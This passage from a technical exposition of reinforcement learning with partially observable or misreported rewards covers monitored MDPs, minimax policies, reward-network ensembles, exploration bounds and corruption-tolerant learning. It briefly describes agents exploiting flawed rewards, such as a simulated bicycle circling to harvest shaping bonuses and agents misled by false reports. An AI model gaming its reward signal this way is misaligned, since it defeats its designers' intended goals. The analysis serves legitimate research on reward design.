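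The objection is that the agent gives up good options it cannot verify. If the treasure is on the left, the agent loses 0.9 in every episode and never finds out. In a house where nobody can inspect the attic, bathroom and garden, a minimax agent treats every action in those places as earning the worst possible reward and avoids working there if it can.

Minimax regret is less cautious because it also counts the loss from missing the treasure. In the example, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret goes left about 8 per cent of the time and up otherwise. If the snake were worth only −1, it would go left 45 per cent of the time. Minimax regret gives a weaker guarantee, however, because its policy averages about −0.73 when the −10 snake is on the left, while going up always earns 0.1.

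Both objectives depend on knowing the limits of the unseen rewards. The minimax policy needs the lower limit because, without one, any policy that might collect an unseen reward has a worst case of minus infinity. If every policy might collect one, the objective can't rank them.

A wrong limit can also be dangerous. In the nine-cell grid, suppose the monitor never shows the reward for one cell on the direct route to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.99 plus that reward, and the safe route is worth about 0.95. A minimax agent therefore takes the direct route if its assumed lower limit is above about −0.04. A designer who has seen only rewards of 0 and 1 might set the limit to 0. If the cell gives −10, the agent crosses it in every episode for a return of −9.01 and never sees a report that reveals the mistake. If the designer sets the limit to −10 and the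 cell gives 0, the agent takes the safe route and loses only about 0.04.

Ties can also make the minimax objective permit a suboptimal policy. Suppose the robot knows that delivering a parcel to the left neighbour earns the lowest possible reward, but it can never see the reward for delivering one to the right neighbour. Going right is optimal in every member of the class, so the problem is solvable. In the worst member, both choices earn the same reward, so the minimax objective also permits going left. Kazemipour and colleagues state that the minimax-optimal policy is an optimal policy in every solvable problem. This is true under their narrower definition, but not under the original one unless the agent breaks such ties correctly.

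### Guessing from similar states

The worst case includes rewards that few designers would take seriously, such as a penalty for watering a dry plant in the one corner the camera misses. Parisi and colleagues describe an agent that receives feedback while it cleans dishes but never while it waters plants. It could learn from the dishes that spilling water is bad and apply this to the plants. A reward table can't do this, because it learns each entry separately.

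Mohammedalamen and Bowling replace the table with a neural network in a 2025 preprint and a 2026 journal article. The network predicts the reward from an environment state and action, and it trains only on rewards that the monitor shows. A second network estimates Q-values, and its targets use the predicted rewards. The method is a version of the deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table to estimate Q-values.

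The agent is the plant-watering robot described earlier. It earns a reward of 1 for watering a plant that is fully or partly dry, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. At each step there is a 5 per cent chance that one plant becomes drier, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The network's input is a square of 11 by 11 cells centred on the robot.

In the simplest task, the robot can ask for monitoring at any step for a penalty of 0.2, so it can observe any reward. The robot with a reward network learned to water the plants without asking and came close to the best possible return. Robots that treated ⊥ as 0, or skipped the update when they received it, kept asking, even though they also used neural networks.

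The next task removes the request and monitors only the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because watering plants on the right might earn −1 without the robot seeing it. A minimax agent with a reward table would stay on the left, because it would assume every step on the right earns −1. The robot with a reward network watered plants on both sides and earned nearly the same reward on each, averaged over 10 training runs. The robot that treated ⊥ as 0 ignored the right half completely. The robot that skipped updates watered some plants there but avoided those near walls.

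Mohammedalamen and Bowling divide the network's mean squared error on hidden rewards by its error on shown rewards to measure how well its predictions carry over. They call a ratio far above 1 overgeneralization. In the half-monitored room the ratio was 1.004, so the predictions were about as accurate for hidden rewards as for shown ones.

This success is consistent with the impossibility proof because it depended on the task's designers giving both halves of the room the same reward rule. If watering plants on the right had earned −1, the robot would have had the same observations and learned the same behaviour, which would have been wrong. The choice of input also helped. The network receives a view of the room from the robot's position, so a plant on the right looks like a plant on the left except near walls.

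### Watering the cacti

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put four cacti and four ordinary plants in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus earns −1, but the robot never observes this penalty. The network's input is different for the two, with the code 110 for an ordinary plant and 011 for a cactus. The robot still watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

The training data could not have corrected the network's error on cactuses, because all the plants with visible rewards were ordinary ones. The network could fit the data perfectly whether it predicted 1 or −1 for a dry cactus. More training made its predictions for ordinary plants more accurate but left the cactus error high.

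The overgeneralization ratio in this task was about 2 billion. It is a poor measure of how badly the robot behaved, because its denominator, the error on shown rewards, was close to zero and kept shrinking during training. The watering rate is a better measure. A minimax agent would have avoided the mistake by staying out of the right half, but it would also have left the four ordinary plants there dry.

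### Caution based on disagreement

Mohammedalamen and Bowling address this by training many reward networks instead of one. The networks learn from the same visible rewards but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to be similar for familiar inputs, where the data determine the answer, and to differ for unfamiliar ones. The spread of the predictions therefore roughly measures the agent's uncertainty about a reward it has never seen.

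The k-of-N method uses this uncertainty to make the policy cautious. In each round of training, the algorithm draws N networks at random and updates the policy using the average of the k least favourable ones. A smaller k makes the policy more cautious, while setting k equal to N gives the ordinary average.

Suppose seven of ten networks predict 1 for watering an unfamiliar plant and three predict −1. Doing nothing earns 0. The average prediction is 0.4, so a 10-of-10 policy waters the plant. The average of the five lowest is −0.2, so a 5-of-10 policy does nothing, as does a 1-of-10 policy.

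The test used a botanical garden with ordinary plants and cacti in both halves and four plants of new types in the unmonitored half. The experimenters trained 500 reward networks and counted how often each policy watered each type. The table gives average waterings per episode over 30 runs and leaves out three new types that the policies almost never watered.

| Type of plant | One network | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
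|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New type, code 100 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New type, code 111 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The single network watered type 100 about as often as ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated this type as a "super-plant" because 100 is the exact opposite of the cactus code 011. The cautious policies watered type 100 about a fifth as often and still watered the ordinary plants in the unmonitored half. They are therefore less restrictive than the minimax policy, which would treat all plants there as equally suspect.

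Most of the reduction came from using many networks rather than from focusing on the pessimistic ones. Waterings of type 100 fell from 4.01 with a single network to 1.23 with the 10-of-10 policy, which has no built-in caution, and to 0.75 with the 1-of-10 policy. The single-network figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

The garden was easier than the cactus task in that its monitored half contained cacti, so the training data included plants that are bad to water. If every plant in the training data is good to water, all 500 networks may predict that watering a cactus is good too. The k-of-N method would then give the same wrong answer as a single network, because it uses only the reward functions that its networks learn, while the minimax objective covers every reward function that fits the observations.

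### Guarantees that no longer apply

The convergence proof for the reward table does not extend to these agents, because the proof requires the error in every estimated reward to shrink to zero. A neural network can confidently predict a reward that was never shown to it, but that prediction is not guaranteed to approach the true value.

When a network stores the Q-values, an update for one state changes the estimates for others, so the proof's contraction argument also fails, even if the monitor shows every reward.

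The experiments also depart from the theory in other ways. The robot's 11-by-11 window covers the whole 10-by-10 grid only when the robot is near the centre, so two different states can look the same. The exploration rate stops falling at 0.1, so the training policy never becomes fully greedy.

Longer training sometimes made the robot perform worse. In the task with monitoring requests, its return fell after about 6 million steps and it began asking for monitoring again. In the half-monitored room, rewards in both halves declined after 5 to 7 million steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling hypothesize that the cause is plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn from new data.

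A weaker guarantee holds if the designer keeps a table for the Q-values and uses a network only for the rewards. Once the reward network has finished training, Q-learning converges to the optimal policy for the predicted rewards. If each prediction is within δ of the true average reward, the value of any policy under the predicted rewards differs from its true value by at most δ/(1 − γ). The true value of the learned policy is therefore at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy.

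With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 200δ, so an error of 0.01 per prediction could lower the return by up to 2. For a dry cactus that the network mistakes for an ordinary plant, δ is about 2 and the limit is 400. That is more than the largest possible gap between two policies when rewards lie between −1 and 1, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee. The agent also cannot measure δ from its own experience, because the largest errors may be in the rewards it never sees.

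## How long learning takes

The reward-table proof guarantees that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy, but it puts no limit on how long this takes. Suppose a monitor has ten levels and shows rewards only at the top one. At each level, one action takes the agent up a level, nine send it back to the bottom, and one does nothing. An agent that knows the right sequence reaches the top in nine steps, but one that acts at random needs about 1.2 billion on average, even though it tries everything infinitely often, as the theorem requires. Kazemipour and colleagues use a three-level version of this monitor in their tests.

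Two algorithms search for hidden rewards more systematically. Directed Exploration-Exploitation sends the agent to whatever it has tried least. Monitored MBIE-EB sets aside whole episodes for observing new rewards and has a bound on the number of steps at which the agent performs poorly.

### Why random exploration and optimism fail

Random exploration is slow even when every reward is visible. In a corridor of 20 cells, an agent that moves left or right at random takes 380 steps on average to get from one end to the other, while an agent that walks straight there takes 19. A monitor adds to the delay, because the agent has to be in the right monitor state as well as the right cell.

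The usual remedy is optimism, but a hidden reward never lowers the agent's high initial estimates, so the optimistic agent in the corridor with two coins keeps collecting the small one. A reward table alone does not solve this problem, because its entries for the coins are wrong until the agent sees the rewards, and the Q-values based on those entries lead the agent away from the button that would reveal the rewards.

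In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi and colleagues tested a purely optimistic agent with a reward table. It did very well when movement was deterministic and all rewards were visible, but a monitor that hid non-zero rewards half the time was enough to make it settle on bad policies. Posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a plausible model of the world at random and acts optimally for it, has a similar weakness. The agent never presses the button if pressing it is suboptimal in every plausible model.

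An optimistic agent may forever pursue a reward it can never observe. Kazemipour and colleagues tested such an agent in a grid where some cells give −10 but the monitor always returns ⊥ for them. The agent never observed the −10, so its estimates for those cells stayed high and it kept going back to them.

### Directed Exploration-Exploitation

Parisi and colleagues' solution is to stop using value estimates to guide exploration. At step t, the agent picks as its goal the pair of joint state and joint action that it has tried least often. It then computes

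β_t = ln t / N(goal)

where N(goal) is the number of times it has tried that pair. If β_t is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. A fixed order breaks ties, so the agent doesn't change its goal halfway there.

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the agent explores at step 1,000 unless it has tried every pair at least 14 times. By step 1,000,000, the required number has risen only to 28. The agent therefore never permanently stops exploring, but it spends a shrinking share of its time on it.

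To navigate, the agent learns a successor function for every possible goal, which estimates the discounted number of times it will reach the goal if it tries to do so as often as possible. It learns this function by Q-learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. The agent can always observe this artificial reward, whatever the monitor does, because it always sees its own joint state and action. In the corridor, one of the goals is to collect the large coin with the monitor on, so the agent eventually presses the button, regardless of its Q-values.

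The successor function does not always give the shortest average trip. Discounting gives little weight to very late arrivals, so when movement is random the agent may prefer a route that is usually quick but occasionally takes extremely long. The agent also takes some random actions on the way because its early estimates are poor.

The convergence proof assumes a finite limit D on the expected number of steps to any goal from any state. Such a limit exists only if every joint state is reachable from every other, which is again the assumption of an ergodic process. Before step t, the agent can have set out for any one goal at most (ln t)/β̄ + 1 times, where β̄ is the threshold, because by then it would have tried that pair often enough. With |S| joint states and |A| joint actions, the expected share of time spent exploring is therefore less than

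|S| |A| D ( (ln t)/β̄ + 1 ) / t

which tends to zero. Random wandering also satisfies the assumption, but with a much larger D, such as 380 instead of 19 in the corridor.

This is slightly weaker than the GLIE condition that Parisi and colleagues set out to prove. The agent never stops making exploratory trips, but the fraction of steps spent on them goes to zero. That is enough for the Q-values to converge and for almost all late steps to be greedy. The formula bounds the time spent exploring, but not how long the estimates take to become accurate.

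The method is inefficient mainly because it tries to visit every pair of joint state and joint action equally often. Suppose a grid has 36 cells and five moves, and the monitor has four experts, one of whom is available at random at each step. There are 180 environment rewards to learn but 2,880 pairs to visit, and the agent sees a reward in only a quarter of them. It also needs 2,880 successor functions with 2,880 entries each, or about 8.3 million numbers.

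### A separate bonus for each unknown

Monitored MBIE-EB, by Kazemipour and colleagues, extends model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus, a 2008 algorithm by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman. The agent estimates the transition rule and the rewards, then computes a policy from these estimates instead of learning Q-values directly from experience. Each estimate carries a bonus that shrinks as data accumulate.

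In a monitored MDP there are three unknowns, and the agent learns them at different speeds. Monitored MBIE-EB therefore gives each its own bonus. When the agent has seen the environment reward at least once, it plans as if the total reward were

R̄^e(s^e, a^e) + β^e/√N(s^e, a^e) + R̄^m(s^m, a^m) + β^m/√N(s^m, a^m) + β/√N(s, a)

R̄^e and R̄^m are the average rewards observed so far, and β^e, β^m and β are constants. N(s^e, a^e) counts only the visible environment rewards, N(s^m, a^m) counts uses of the monitor action in that monitor state, and N(s, a) counts visits to the joint pair. The last bonus accounts for uncertainty about where the action leads.

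The household robot with 50 environment states had 200 environment rewards, 4 monitor rewards and 800 joint pairs. After 100 phone calls with the owner away, the robot knows the monitor reward for such a call in every room. Under a single bonus based on joint pairs, that reward would count as nearly unknown wherever the robot had rarely called.

If the agent has never seen the environment reward, it replaces the first two terms with the lowest possible reward. This pessimism leads to the minimax-optimal policy when some rewards stay hidden, but it also makes the agent avoid actions whose rewards it just hasn't seen yet.

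The algorithm therefore has two kinds of episode. In an optimize episode, the agent follows the plan above. In an observe episode, it ignores the task and plans for the reward

[ 1 − exp(−b/N(s, a)) ] + β^obs/√N(s, a)

where b and β^obs are constants. The term in square brackets applies only while the environment reward for that action remains unseen. It is an upper estimate of the probability that the next attempt will reveal the reward, given that all N(s, a) attempts so far have failed. With b = 3, it is 26 per cent after 10 failures, 3 per cent after 100 and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. The agent thus persists with a reward that might still appear and gradually gives up on one that never does.

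### The bound

Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first finite-time guarantee for monitored MDPs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but

Õ( |S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ) )

time steps. The bad steps need not all come at the beginning.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| \|S\|, \|A\| | numbers of joint states and joint actions |
| H | maximum number of steps in an episode |
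| ε | largest acceptable shortfall in value |
| δ | probability that the guarantee fails |
| γ | discount factor |
| ρ | smallest non-zero probability that a joint state and action show the environment reward |
| Õ | "at most proportional to", ignoring logarithms, including the one that contains δ |

Rewards that never appear do not make ρ zero, because its definition leaves them out. The bound therefore covers unsolvable problems too.

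The formula multiplies several factors that slow learning. To get within ε of the best value, the agent needs estimates accurate to about ε(1 − γ)². Averaging n samples reduces the error by a factor of about √n, so each of the |S||A| state-action pairs needs about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) visible rewards, which takes 1/ρ times as many attempts. While the policy is still bad, an episode may have only about an ε(1 − γ) chance of reaching a pair that needs more data, which adds a factor of 1/(ε(1 − γ)). Each episode lasts up to H steps, which adds a factor of H.

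The proof derives this formula only for the case where 1/ρ is larger than |S|. Otherwise, learning the transition rule takes longer than learning the rewards, and |S| replaces 1/ρ. A fuller statement of the bound would therefore use the larger of 1/ρ and |S|.

Another weak point in the proof is that it counts an unmonitored action as known once the agent has learned where the action leads and what monitor reward it brings, even though the estimate of the environment reward may still depend on only a few reports. When it does, the action's bonus stays high, because repeating the action unmonitored adds no reports. The agent could then keep choosing the action for that bonus, as an ordinary optimistic agent would. Observe episodes produce more reports because they favour rarely tried pairs, but the proof does not show that they produce enough when 1/ρ exceeds |S|.

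### When one reward in twenty is visible

If ρ falls from 1 to 0.05, the published formula gives a value 20 times larger. On average, the agent needs 20 attempts to see a reward once and 2,000 to see it 100 times. If every monitored step carries a penalty of 0.2, the average penalty per observed reward rises from 0.2 to 4. The delay also varies a lot. After 20 attempts, the agent still has a 36 per cent chance of having seen nothing, and this chance falls below 5 per cent only after 59 attempts.

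A grid of 36 cells with an on/off monitor has 72 joint states. The fuller bound does not change when ρ falls to 0.05, because 1/0.05 is 20, which is less than 72. It begins to grow only when ρ drops below 1/72, or about 1.4 per cent. Poor visibility can still slow learning above that threshold, because the bound allows for the worst possible transition rule. In a deterministic grid, one visit is enough to learn where a move leads, so waiting for rewards is likely to take up most of the learning time at much higher values of ρ.

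The bound is also far too large to predict actual training times. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the published formula gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ steps when ρ is 1 and 3.6 × 10¹⁸ when ρ is 0.05, with five actions, episodes of 50 steps, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, but Kazemipour and colleagues plot their training curves in thousands of steps.

### Why no algorithm avoids the factor 1/ρ

A better algorithm might reduce other parts of the bound, but some dependence on 1/ρ is unavoidable. Kazemipour and colleagues show this with a multi-armed bandit, which is an MDP with one state. Each of its k arms gives a reward of 0 or 1 with an unknown probability. In 2004, Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved that any algorithm that reliably finds an arm within ε of the best needs at least about k/ε² pulls on average for some set of arms.

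Suppose that each reward is visible only with probability ρ, and that an algorithm could find a good arm in fewer than k/(ρε²) pulls. We could then run this algorithm on an ordinary bandit by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability ρ for each pull it requests. On heads we would pull the real arm and pass on the reward, and on tails we would report ⊥ without pulling anything. The algorithm's observations would have the same distribution as before, so it would still find a good arm, but with fewer than k/ε² real pulls, which contradicts the result of Mannor and Tsitsiklis.

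The same obstacle can occur in a larger problem. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an MDP in which the agent waits in an empty state and reaches the bandit with probability 1 − γ at each step. When γ is 0.99, the agent waits about 100 steps for each pull. If it can learn a pull's outcome only from the reward, and the monitor reveals one reward in twenty, it waits about 2,000 steps for each pull whose reward it sees.

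The lower bound leaves open whether the other factors are necessary. In ordinary reinforcement learning with episodes of fixed length, *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm whose sample requirement grows as 1/ε², and proves that this rate is the best possible. The monitored bound grows as 1/ε³, which is 100 times worse at ε = 0.01. Although the first result counts the samples needed to learn good policies and the second counts bad steps during learning, the comparison suggests that the monitored bound is loose. Kazemipour and colleagues expect that better rules for when to stop observing could improve it.

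### Results on small grids

Kazemipour and colleagues compared their algorithm with Directed Exploration-Exploitation, the best earlier method, using 30 runs and a discount factor of 0.99. Every 100 steps they paused training and tested the current greedy policy.

River Swim tests only exploration, because all rewards are visible. The agent moves along a river. Moving left always works and leads to a small reward, while moving right often fails against the current but leads to a reward of 1. Monitored MBIE-EB learned much faster than the directed agent, which still depends on some random actions. A random move to the left can undo a move to the right that took several attempts.

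Bottleneck adds several cells whose reward of −10 the monitor never shows. The agent should reach a treasure worth 1, ignore gold worth 0.1, and avoid both these cells and a snake, which also gives −10. The agent turns the monitor on and off with a button, as in the Button grid. Monitored MBIE-EB found the minimax-optimal policy both when the active monitor always showed the remaining rewards and when it showed them only 5 per cent of the time, though the second case took much longer.

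The directed agent kept visiting the hidden −10 cells. Its reward table started with random values between −0.1 and 0.1, as its designers recommend for solvable problems, so it estimated the reward of those cells as close to zero. The starting values caused this failure, rather than the agent's exploration method. When Kazemipour and colleagues started the table at −10, the agent could learn to avoid the cells, but it was still slower, especially with monitors that had many states and actions.

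They also tested their algorithm with parts removed. With optimism alone, the agent did well when every reward was visible in some monitor state, but kept returning to hidden cells when some rewards were never visible. With pessimism but no observe episodes, it did well when the active monitor always showed the observable rewards, because one attempt was then enough to tell whether a reward was observable. When the monitor showed these rewards only 5 per cent of the time, the agent failed because it gave up on rewards it would have seen with more attempts.

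The broadest comparison used Parisi and colleagues' 48 benchmarks, which combine eight environments with six monitors and are all solvable. Monitored MBIE-EB did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

Knowing the monitor in advance sped up learning further. If a robot's designers know how its camera works, they can give the robot the monitor's transition rule, rewards and probabilities of showing a reward, so it only has to learn the environment. In Bottleneck with 5 per cent visibility, an agent with this knowledge needed about 30 per cent fewer steps on average to find the minimax-optimal policy.

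These tests measure what the agent has learned, not how well it behaves while learning. In the published settings, the agent is allowed log₁.₀₀₅(k) observe episodes by episode k. This exceeds k until about episode 1,460, so the agent spends nearly all of its episodes until then observing. The directed agent used a threshold of 0.01, so with 360 joint pairs it would explore for at least 470,000 steps before first acting greedily. An agent learning in a real house would incur the penalties of all this exploration.

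### Counts, tables and hand-tuned constants

The theoretical version of Monitored MBIE-EB is impractical because it puts all the observe episodes first, and for the 72-state grid the formula requires about 10¹⁷ of them. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore used the logarithmic schedule and tuned the bonus constants by hand for each environment. The proof does not cover these settings, so the experiments are better evidence for the algorithm's design than for the bound.

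Both algorithms also rely on counting visits, which works only if the agent returns to exactly the same state. A robot with a camera may never see the same image twice. Kazemipour and colleagues suggest pseudocounts, which estimate how familiar a state is from its similarity to earlier ones, but did not test this. Parisi and colleagues suggest replacing the separate successor functions with one neural network that takes the goal as an input. Choosing the least-tried goal would still be difficult, because a continuous space has infinitely many untried goals.

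Mohammedalamen and Bowling's 2026 plant-watering experiments moved monitored MDPs beyond tables, but their agents used ordinary ε-greedy exploration rather than an extension of either exploration method. This was enough because rewards were easy to see. The agent only had to request monitoring with a single action, which a random choice selected half the time, or enter the monitored half of the room. Unlike the ten-level monitor, none of the tasks required a long sequence of actions to make a reward visible, so the experiments don't show how an agent with a neural network would find such rewards in a reasonable time.

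## False reports: which can be tolerated and which cannot

If a monitor reports wrong numbers, the reward table converges to the average report R̃(s^e, a^e) for each pair of environment state and environment action, instead of the average reward. If this average is the same in every monitor state, the convergence proof works with R̃ in place of R^e, and the agent learns a policy that is optimal for R̃ plus the monitor reward. The false reports do harm only if, under the true rewards, that policy is worse than the best one.

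If the average report differs between monitor states, the table also depends on how often the agent is in each state. Suppose the owner always reports 1 for a chore and a camera always reports 0. A robot that does the chore equally often under each monitor records an average of 0.5, while one that mostly avoids the camera records nearly 1.

### Noise and shaping

Random errors that average to zero leave R̃ equal to R^e, so they only slow learning down. Some systematic errors are harmless too. Designers even add them on purpose, in a practice called reward shaping, to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies if it is based on a potential, which is a number Φ(s) for each state. When the agent moves from s to s′, the monitor adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the report. Along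 any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because all the other terms cancel. The value of every policy from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

For the robot in the hall and the kitchen, with a discount factor of 0.9, we can set the potentials to the optimal values of the two states, which are 8 for the hall and 10 for the kitchen.

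| State and action | True reward | Shaped report |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | −0.8 |
| Hall, move | −1 | 0 |
| Kitchen, stay | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen, move | 0 | −2.8 |

All four reports are false, but the optimal policy is unchanged and is now easier to find, because the best action in each state has the highest immediate report. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaped reports makes the same updates as an agent that sees the true rewards and starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. In Q-learning, the effect of the starting estimates eventually disappears, so the effect of this kind of shaping does too.

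Other bonuses can be disastrous. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 at a goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away, a step towards it appears to earn 2 and a step away −1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever and appear to earn 1 per round trip. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw this behaviour in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point. Subtracting 3 for each step away fixes the problem because a round trip then appears to earn its true reward of −2.

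Ng and colleagues also showed that potential-based bonuses are the only additive bonuses that are safe in every environment. Other changes can be safe in a particular environment, such as lowering the report for an action that is already suboptimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

Parisi and colleagues cite reward shaping as a reason to think a monitor need not be truthful. But their monitor function can't produce shaped reports in general, because its inputs don't include the environment state before and after the move. In the rest of this discussion, we let the monitor function use the environment state.

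False reports may slow learning even when the best action still looks best. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of learning Q-values. If a bad action gets a mediocre report that is above the agent's current average, the agent can stall near that action before moving on to the best one.

### Constant offsets and changes of scale

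Suppose a miscalibrated sensor adds the same number c to every report. In a task that never ends, this shifts the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), which does no harm because the policies keep the same ranking. But when episodes can end, the agent receives the offset only while the episode continues, so the offset rewards or punishes it for continuing, depending on the sign of c.

In the nine-cell grid, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a sensor that adds a constant c to every report, an agent next to the goal expects 1 + c from entering it and 100c from wandering forever. It therefore avoids the goal if c is above about 0.01. A large negative c makes the agent hurry. If c is −3, the two-move route across the −10 penalty cell appears to be worth −14.98 and the safe six-move route −16.60, so the agent crosses the penalty cell.

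A constant offset is a form of potential-based shaping in which every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ). If no reports follow the end of an episode, the final state must have a potential of 0. The last report would then have to include an offset of c/(1 − γ), or 100c in the grid, to make up for the offsets the agent will no longer receive, but a miscalibrated sensor adds only c.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless in an ordinary MDP, but in a monitored MDP, multiplying only the environment rewards changes their weight relative to the monitor rewards. When the agent in the Button grid stands in the button's cell with the monitor on, pressing the button first is worth 0.98 and going straight to the goal is worth 0.59. If the sensor reports in cents while the monitoring penalty is in dollars, these options appear to be worth 98.0 and 98.6, so the agent goes straight to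 the goal and leaves the monitor on.

Exaggerated reports are harmless in an invariant monitored MDP. If the monitor multiplies reports by k > 1, the agent maximizes the true total plus k − 1 times the environment reward, and invariance means that some policy maximizes both. Understated reports can still mislead the agent. The N-Monitor task is invariant, but if its reports are a twentieth of the true rewards, entering the goal appears to be worth about 0.05. Querying the wrong monitor forever, for 0.001 each time, is worth 0.1, so the agent never enters the goal.

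A stricter requirement is that the agent should never lose true reward by switching to a policy with better reports, even if neither policy is optimal. This matters for an agent that stops learning early. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if the set of possible policies is rich enough, reports meet this requirement only if they rank all policies exactly as the true rewards do or rank them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem. Other reports can meet the requirement when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies.

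### Known error rates

If designers know how often a monitor makes each kind of mistake, they can correct for the mistakes on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, start with a reward that is either high (r₊) or low (r₋). The monitor reports a high reward as low with probability e₊ and a low reward as high with probability e₋, in every state. The agent replaces each report with a surrogate reward:

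report r₊ → [ (1 − e₋) r₊ − e₊ r₋ ] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

report r₋ → [ (1 − e₊) r₋ − e₋ r₊ ] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

Suppose an inspector passes or fails each batch of dishes. The true reward is 1 for a clean batch and 0 for a dirty one, but the inspector fails 30 per cent of clean batches and passes 10 per cent of dirty ones. The surrogate reward is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for a pass and −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17, for a fail. On average, a clean batch earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and a dirty one earns 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0. Since the surrogate rewards equal the true rewards on average, Q-learning converges to the optimal values.

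With more than two reward levels, the error rates form a matrix C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability of reporting level k when the true level is j. The surrogate rewards are C⁻¹R, where R lists the true levels, so C must be invertible.

The correction makes the rewards noisier. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of samples the agent needs grows by a factor of 1/det(C)². For two levels, det(C) is 1 − e₊ − e₋, so the factor is about 2.8 for the dish inspector and 100 if both error rates are 45 per cent. At 50 per cent each, a report contains no information about the reward. If an inspector always gives the opposite verdict and the designer knows this, the reports are as useful as truthful ones.

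Without the correction, the inspector's average report is 0.1 plus 0.6 times the true reward. This shifts and rescales the reward, which matters only if episodes can end or there are monitor rewards. Episodes can end in Wang and colleagues' CartPole experiments, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 per step until the pole falls, up to 200 steps. The monitor falsely reports some of these rewards as −1. If it does so more than half the time, the average report is negative and an agent that trusts the reports should let the pole fall. With heavy noise, Q-learning scored 56.6 when trained on the raw reports and 177.6 when trained on the surrogate rewards.

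With three or more reward levels, errors can change the optimal policy even in a task that never ends. If a monitor reports a reward of 2 as 0 in 60 per cent of cases, the average report is 0.8, so an action that always earns 1 appears better. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix model to continuous rewards and covers errors that change the optimal policy.

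An agent that doesn't know the error rates can estimate them if each state and action always gives the same true reward. It takes the most common report for each state and action as the true reward and counts how often the other reports occur. In CartPole, Q-learning scored 172.1 with estimated rates, nearly as much as with known rates. But if a state produces the same false report every time, the agent takes that report as the true reward, and the estimate doesn't reveal the error.

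### Occasional false reports

A monitor might be right most of the time and occasionally report an arbitrary number. A plain average gives no protection, since a single false report of 1,000,000 shifts the average of 1,000 reports by about 1,000. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) studies a monitor that replaces each report with probability p < 1/2. The replacement can be any number and can depend on the state, the action and the past, but whether a report is replaced is independent of all three.

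If the true rewards are deterministic, the agent can use the median of the reports for each state and action. Most of the reports are eventually exact, so the median equals the true reward. For random rewards, Maity and Mitra use a trimmed mean, which discards extreme reports and averages the rest. They also reject any estimate outside a plausible range.

Some error then remains however much data the agent collects. If the rewards have standard deviation σ, no algorithm can guarantee an error in the Q-values smaller than a constant times σ√p/(1 − γ). With the noise from the earlier experiments (σ = 0.05), a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and one false report in a hundred (p = 0.01), this expression is 0.5, half the value of the goal. The agent can't avoid the error because a few false reports can look just like rare but genuine rewards. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State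 Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends the model to monitors that sometimes also misreport the next state.

Other models limit the total size of the errors. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) defines a corruption budget by adding up the largest error in any state and action at each step. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), which studies learning from human comparisons, gives an algorithm whose regret contains a term proportional to the budget, as long as the designer knows an upper limit on the budget. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that a standard optimistic method that ignores corruption can do much worse, with regret of order ω√K over K rounds for a budget of ω. For 10,000 rounds and a budget of 10, that is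 about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

These guarantees don't help against a fault that recurs in the same place. If a sensor always fails in one room, every report from that room is false, and so is their median. The corruption budget also grows at every step, even while the agent is elsewhere, because it counts the largest error in any state. A regret term proportional to the budget therefore grows linearly with the number of steps, so the bound no longer shows that the agent learns anything.

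### Errors of limited size

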